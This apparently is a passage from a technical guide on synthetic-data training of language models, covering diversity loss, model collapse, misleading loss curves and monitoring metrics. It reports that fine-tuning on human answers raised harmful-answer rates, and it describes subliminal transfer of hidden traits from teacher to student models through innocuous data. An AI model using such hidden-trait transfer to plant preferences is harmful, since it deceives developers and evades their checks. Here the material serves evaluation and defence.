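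Training on human answers weakened safety even more on plain harmful requests, raising the share of seriously harmful answers from 1% to 47% for the smaller model and from 5% to 24% for the larger one. With synthetic data, the share never exceeded 8%. But the models trained on human answers also wrote much worse replies, which would make some of the harmful ones less useful to an attacker. A developer who changes teachers to gain variety should therefore rerun the safety tests, including jailbreaks, even if the new data contains nothing harmful.

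### Protecting variety from pretraining

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model both how to answer and which topics, places and characters to choose. Springer and colleagues want the model to learn the first from fine-tuning and keep the second from pretraining. Their method, annotation-anchored training, has three stages:

1. **Pretraining:** Another model writes short tags for each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage.
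2. **Fine-tuning:** Each example contains the prompt, tags for the response, and the response. The tags don't count toward the loss, so the model learns to write a response that fits them without learning which tags are common in the fine-tuning data. (In 0.3% of examples, the tag names do count, which keeps the format stable.)
3. **Generation:** The model writes tags for itself and then a response that fits them. The developer deletes the tags.

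One story in their examples began from the tags "LOCATION:Baghdad" and "ENTITY:Mir Hussein". To measure variety, they had a model label features of each story, such as its genre, setting and main character's name, and averaged the entropy of the labels:

| | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
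| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

At 2.5 billion parameters, the loss of entropy fell from 1.68 to 0.26. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks was nearly the same as with ordinary fine-tuning (62.3% and 62.4%).

The main drawback is that the model must be pretrained with the tags. When Springer and colleagues applied only the fine-tuning stage to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model, entropy reached 7.06, less than halfway from ordinary fine-tuning to the full method. Without tags at generation, the 2.5-billion-parameter model's entropy was 7.01, little higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Most people who make synthetic data can't repeat pretraining, so for them the method is mainly something to look for in future models. Asking an existing assistant to brainstorm before writing raised its entropy, but not to the base model's level.

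Springer and colleagues have tested the method only on small models and mostly on open-ended text. They suggest that tags for math could describe a proof strategy, but leave this to future work.

### Habits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a teacher's habits from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. *On the Transfer of Output Diversity via Synthetic Data in Language Models*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that this includes how varied the teacher's outputs are. Models trained on number sequences written by another model were tested on their choice of nouns and on creative tasks, and the teacher's tendencies partly carried over. Stronger fine-tuning could cause collapse, while repeated rounds of lighter training preserved diversity and slightly improved it.

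Other experiments make this kind of transfer plausible. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase ordinary text. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it.

At least with numbers, much of the signal seems to lie in how often the teacher uses each one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in a teacher's sequences with a random draw from the distribution of the teacher's first numbers. The new sequences kept 40–92% of the original effect across four traits and three versions of a small model. Such a signal exists only in the frequencies, so no single row could reveal it.

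A narrow teacher might therefore make a student's stories less varied even if the developer uses that teacher only for math or code. The transfer in the number-replacement experiment was between copies of the same model, so it may be weaker between unrelated models. The easiest way to check is to have the student write a few hundred stories before and after training and count the skeletons in each set.

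### Choosing by task

When a task has one right answer in one format, such as extracting dates from invoices, losing variety does little harm. One accurate teacher is enough, and reverse KL helps because it concentrates the student's probability on the teacher's most likely tokens.

In math and code, a program can often pick the correct answer out of several attempts, so it is useful for a model to try different methods. Forward KL on saved teacher text is a sensible starting point because it takes little compute and gave stable results when Piskorz and colleagues tested it. In their tests, a low learning rate kept the student's scores on other benchmarks within 1.3 points of their starting values, while a rate five times higher lowered them by 11 to 14 points.

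Student-written text is worth the extra computation if the student will face harder problems than it trained on. In the same study, it improved results on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle under both divergences, although the advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues found a benefit on ordinary test problems too. With forward KL, their student averaged 67.2% on MATH500 when it wrote all the training text and 64.5% when the teacher wrote about half. A developer who already uses reverse KL on student-written text can add the forward term at uncertain tokens and compare how many problems the student solves in eight attempts with and without it.

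For stories, exam questions and other open-ended text, the training data probably matters more than the choice of divergence. The distillation experiments here all used questions with checkable answers, so applying their results to fiction is a guess. Forward KL is still the safer choice, because it penalizes a student for dropping openings the teacher uses. A developer who wants a teacher's skills without its style could use reverse KL on student-written text, which Piskorz and colleagues found reduced accidental copying of style, but this may also reduce variety.

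A developer can find out what to change by counting the distinct skeletons in text from the teacher, the student before training and the student after training, using the same prompts and sampling settings. If the trained student produces about as many as the teacher but far fewer than it did before training, the developer needs a more varied teacher or dataset. If it produces far fewer than the teacher, the objective or the learning rate is the more likely cause.

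## Checking training when the loss looks healthy

Training loss is an average over all the tokens in the data, so it can be low because the model has learned a lot or because many of the tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a model's loss is 0.05 nats per token on boilerplate and 2.0 on content. In a text that is 80% boilerplate, the average is

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 2.0 = 0.44$$

The average loss is 1.03 on a text that is half boilerplate, compared with 0.44 on the first text, although the model has learned the content equally well in both. Halving the content loss on the second text would bring its average down to 0.53, which still looks worse than 0.44.

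The same dilution makes a problem within one run harder to see. If the content loss rises by 0.2 nats in the first text, the average rises by only 0.04, which could pass for noise. Losses on two teachers' texts also aren't comparable, since each includes that teacher's entropy.

### A lower loss and a weaker student

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found a large mismatch between loss and quality. They had two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, solve the same set of about 500,000 math problems, and used only solutions with correct final answers. They then fine-tuned four base models on each teacher's solutions. Training loss settled at 0.2–0.3 on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and around 0.6 on gpt-oss-120b's, but the students with the lower loss did worse on average over five math benchmarks:

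| Student | DeepSeek-R1 as teacher | gpt-oss-120b as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |

Training for longer didn't close the gap, and neither did letting the students write longer answers.

Dilution seems to explain most of the difference in loss. After Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, about 75% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1. The hardest tokens were mostly words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Perhaps" and "Another" for DeepSeek-R1 and "Thus" and "yields" for gpt-oss-120b. On a selection of these words, the average loss was 1.53 for DeepSeek-R1's data and 1.78 for gpt-oss-120b's, a gap of only 14%, while the overall losses differed by at least half. (The selection favors words with high losses, which probably makes the two averages look more alike than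 they would otherwise.)

A connecting word can therefore recur in almost every solution and still be hard to predict.

Li and colleagues attribute the weaker performance of DeepSeek-R1's students to redundant branching. They had another model label the reasoning steps in 100 solutions from each teacher. DeepSeek-R1 proposed a new idea or an alternative in 33% of its steps, and gpt-oss-120b in 23%. After proposing one idea, DeepSeek-R1 went straight to another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b. The students picked up these patterns from their teachers. Deleting a random 10% of the steps in every solution hurt gpt-oss-120b's students more than DeepSeek-R1's, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1's solutions contained more unnecessary steps.

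They then filtered DeepSeek-R1's solutions by the share of steps that contained words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively":

| Solutions kept | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, longer answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4% | 49.5% | 54.9% |
| The 80% with the least branching | 59.4% | 51.2% | 58.0% |
| The 80% with the most branching | 56.4% | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| All but the longest 20% | 54.5% | 44.4% | 48.4% |

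Removing the solutions with the most branching improved the students, while removing the longest ones made them worse, so the gain didn't come from shorter training data. But the filter closed only about a third of the gap with gpt-oss-120b's students, so other causes may also contribute. The study is good evidence that a low loss can be misleading, but it isn't evidence that repeated phrasing made the students worse, and it covers only math and two teachers.

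### Repeated training on a model's own output

Loss can be even more misleading when each generation of a model trains on the last one's output, because the rare content that Shumailov and colleagues found disappearing hardly affects the average loss. Suppose each generation writes 1,000 rows and the next one reproduces their template shares exactly. A template with a share of 0.1% can be missing from one generation by chance, and then it can't come back. The chance that it has vanished after ten generations is 84%. But only about one row in 1,000 of a validation set drawn from the original data would use that template, so even if the loss on such rows rose by 5 nats per token, the average would rise by just 0.005 nats.

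For *Silent Collapse*, Zhang repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own output and tracked two numbers. One was perplexity on real validation text. The other was the average entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts. The table also shows a second run that mixed in 10% real text:

| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real | Perplexity, 10% real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
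| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

In the first run, perplexity improved by about a quarter over two generations while entropy fell by about a quarter. Someone who watched only perplexity would have thought the training was going well.

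Some of that improvement may have come from real text. In Zhang's main experiments, which used TinyStories, the training data was 25%, 50% and 75% synthetic in the first three generations and entirely synthetic from the fourth. If GPT-2 followed the same schedule, its perplexity doubled in the first generation trained without real text.

#### Does entropy give an early warning?

Zhang proposes treating a fall in entropy to below half its starting value as a warning. In five TinyStories runs, the warning always came before visible collapse, by a median of two generations. But Zhang counts collapse as visible only when perplexity exceeds five times its lowest value. GPT-2's entropy first fell below half its starting value in generation 4, three generations before collapse by that definition. Perplexity had already risen from a low of 23 to 50 by then, so a developer watching it would have noticed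 the problem just as soon.

The warning also flags a run that did not collapse. With 10% real text, entropy fell below the 50% threshold in generation 2, yet perplexity never rose above 34 and ended slightly lower than it started. A threshold of 40% would have flagged only the run that collapsed, but not until generation 4, when its perplexity had already doubled. The direction of change separates the two runs one generation sooner, because from generation 3 on, entropy recovered in the run with real text and kept falling in the other.

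Zhang also built a controller that reduces the share of synthetic data when entropy falls. On TinyStories, it prevented collapse and ended with a perplexity of 11.9, using 27% synthetic data on average. A fixed share of 27% did slightly better, at 10.9, and a random schedule with nearly the same average reached 11.6. The benefit therefore seems to come from limiting synthetic data, not from monitoring entropy. Zhang points out that nobody would know the right fixed share in advance and argues that a controller could adapt if the data became less reliable over time. That is plausible, but the comparison didn't include such a change.

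Warning signals are hard to compare unless they raise false alarms equally often. Mullett (2026), in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, required a false-alarm rate of 3–7% on data from financial markets and film recommendations. None of the methods tested, including Mullett's own, had a usable setting in that range. Those systems are very different from language models, but developers should still test any alarm on several healthy training runs before relying on it.

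### Text that looks richer as it gets worse

Measures of variety can improve while a model deteriorates. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, followed GPT-2 over eleven generations, counting the original model as the first. Each generation wrote 3,000 texts, and the next trained on them with no human text added. The model's perplexity on its own output fell from 41.2 to 13.1. Several common measures of complexity rose, but some kinds of sentence nearly disappeared:

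| Feature | Change by the last generation |
|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | +45% |
| Share of different words per 100 words | +10% |
| Passive verbs | −56% |
| Parentheses | −57% |
| Question marks | −92% |

Liu argues that constructions decay faster when they require more nested grammar. Across five models, the rank correlation between grammatical depth and rate of decay was 0.54, while a control run on human text showed almost none (0.04). The correlation for GPT-2 alone was not statistically significant, and features behaved differently across models, with question marks rising by 44% in Pythia-1.4B, for example. The theory also needs an extra assumption to explain why exclamation marks, which require no grammar, fell by 99%. Developers are better off tracking many features than assuming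 that questions will disappear first.

Some of the rise in word variety may come from the sampling settings, because Liu used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026) reports results for a small Qwen model trained on its own output with and without such a penalty. Over nine generations, one of the paper's diversity measures, based on how often two random words match, rose by 0.47 bits with the penalty and fell by 1.18 bits without it.

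These measures can conflict even without a penalty. Srivastava trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations without one, sampling at temperature 1. The share of different words within 100-word windows rose from 0.75 to 0.84, while the number of different words in the whole output fell by 43%. The word "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8% of all words, so the model used its remaining vocabulary more evenly, and the collision-based effective number of words almost doubled. Distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU hardly changed, but perplexity on a held-out novel rose to 3.8 times its starting value.

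The same pattern can be harmless. When Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on human text, the model again used fewer different words and relied less on the most common ones, but its perplexity on the held-out novel improved by 40%. Across the settings tested, the direction of change in an entropy measure didn't reliably show whether a model had deteriorated. The size of the change was a better guide. The size of the change in the number of different words scored 0.97 at identifying damaged models (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), though the generation number alone scored 0.91. Srivastava recommends reporting several diversity measures, using the same sampler and number of words each time, alongside a separate measure of quality.

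#### Facts can fail before fluency

A model can also lose knowledge while keeping its style. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on data that was 25%, 50% or 100% synthetic, and tested it on factual questions. They describe three stages. The answers are reliable at first, then become less accurate while remaining fluent and correctly formatted, and finally the model stops following the instructions. The second stage began sooner with more synthetic data, and they describe only fully synthetic training as moving quickly through all three.

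Training on text about world religions slowed the decline in accuracy on questions about that subject. Accuracy fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 points when training on general text. The test had only 100 questions on the subject, so the slower decline means one fewer correct answer every 18 generations, too small a change to distinguish from no decline. The experiment used one small model and one subject, so the size of the benefit for other models and subjects is unknown.

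Perplexity reflected the damage in that comparison, reaching 170 with general text and 35 with text on religion, but it doesn't show which facts the model has lost. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) propose a more direct test. For each paragraph of training text, they write five questions that each pair a true continuation with a false one, then check whether the model gives the true one a higher probability.

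### When a shared random seed causes the repetition

Some apparent model collapse comes from the sampling software. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, studied vLLM, a program many developers use to run language models. When choosing a token, vLLM divides each candidate's probability by a random number and takes the candidate with the largest result. If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same random numbers at the same position. A token with a small random number can then be chosen in hundreds of unrelated texts.

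Repeated phrasing can appear even in a single dataset, before any training on model output. In one batch, 6–9% of the texts from five models opened with the same three words as another text in the batch. When each request had its own seed, at most 0.3% did.

Reusing the shared seed in every generation makes the problem far worse, because the model learns the phrases that the seed happened to produce and is then sampled with the same random numbers again. After three generations of StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique had fallen from 0.98 to 0.15, and one phrase appeared in nearly every text. The share fell only to 0.95 when the shared seed changed each generation, and stayed above 0.99 when each request had its own seed. The fast collapse didn't occur at temperature 0.7.

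In these runs, each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, fine-tuned separately, so a phrase could pass from one generation to the next only through the text. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes this setup from one that keeps training the same weights, where changes to the model also build up. Results from the two setups aren't directly comparable.

Separate seeds don't make repeated training safe. Of the eight models Liu and Han tested, five still drifted slowly, and three became incoherent within three generations even though their diversity scores stayed high.

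### How much real data helps

Keeping real data in the training set is the best-supported protection against model collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that damage grows without limit when each generation's output replaces the previous data, but stays bounded when the output is added to the previous data. For example, if the original 1,000 rows stay and ten generations add 1,000 rows each, the template that started with one row in 1,000 still has at least one in 11,000, so it can become rarer but can't vanish.

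Even a small share of real text can help a lot. In one of Srivastava's comparisons, perplexity on a held-out novel rose from 50 to 82 over nine generations with 10% real text, but reached 2,189 in the worst run without real text. Real text doesn't account for the whole difference, because the worst run also excluded more of the unlikely tokens when sampling, and the mixed run had more training steps.

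*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison from a single round of self-distillation. A teacher with 300 million parameters had a validation loss of 3.71. Two students of the same size were then trained on equal numbers of tokens. The student whose tokens were half real reached a loss of 3.44, while the student trained entirely on the teacher's output reached 4.07.

Mixing in real data doesn't necessarily preserve variety as well as it preserves perplexity. In Zhang's GPT-2 run with 10% real text, perplexity ended slightly below its starting value, but entropy was still 36% lower. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulating old and new data can prevent collapse but can't by itself make the model better from one iteration to the next. Improvement requires new data that adds something the model didn't already have.

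### What to log

The most useful measurements are ones that the average loss can't replace:

| Measurement | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Loss by token type | Easy boilerplate makes poorly learned content look fine |
| Entropy on fixed prompts | The model narrows while its loss improves |
| Problems solved at least once in many attempts | The model loses alternative methods but keeps its average accuracy |
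| Diversity on human-written prompts | The model's variety depends on the synthetic prompts |
| Results on rare cases | Losses are too infrequent to move the average |

The token groups should be fixed before training starts, because regrouping at every checkpoint gives misleading results. A developer can use the shuffling test to find boilerplate, or separate the tokens that the starting model already predicts with a probability above 0.9 (a loss below 0.105 nats). Suppose three hard tokens have losses of 3, 2 and 1, and training lowers these to 2.5, 0.05 and 0.05. The average for the original group falls from 2.0 to 0.87, but if the script counts only the tokens that are still hard, the average rises to 2.5. The log should also give each group's share of the tokens, so that a change in the data isn't mistaken for learning.

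Entropy measurements need the same prompts and sampling settings at every checkpoint, with no repetition penalty and a separate seed for each request. Entropy per token can stay high when a model reuses a template and varies only the connectives, so a useful second check is to sample 20 answers to each of 50 prompts and count the distinct skeletons. A fall in either number is normal when a general model learns a narrow task. Fine-tuning another copy of that model on human text for the same task shows how large a fall to expect.

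Average accuracy can hide a loss of alternatives. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while another always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. Both average 50%, but in eight attempts per problem the first will solve nearly all 100 at least once and the second will still solve 50. If a model gets $c$ of $n$ sampled answers right, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

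$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 2 of 16 sampled answers are correct, the estimated chance of getting at least one correct answer in eight attempts is 77%. Problems with only a few possible answers are unsuitable for this test, because lucky guesses would raise the score.

Diversity scores can also be high only because the synthetic prompts are varied. Testing the model on a few hundred prompts from real users or textbooks, kept out of training, shows how varied its outputs are without the synthetic prompts. The best comparison is again with human answers to the same prompts.

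Rare cases need their own test set, chosen before training. It might contain unusual question types, facts that appear only once or twice in the training data, and forms of writing the teacher seldom uses. Pairs of true and false continuations work well for testing the facts. Small changes in the score may be noise. With 200 pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so a drop of three points between checkpoints isn't yet a reason to stop training.
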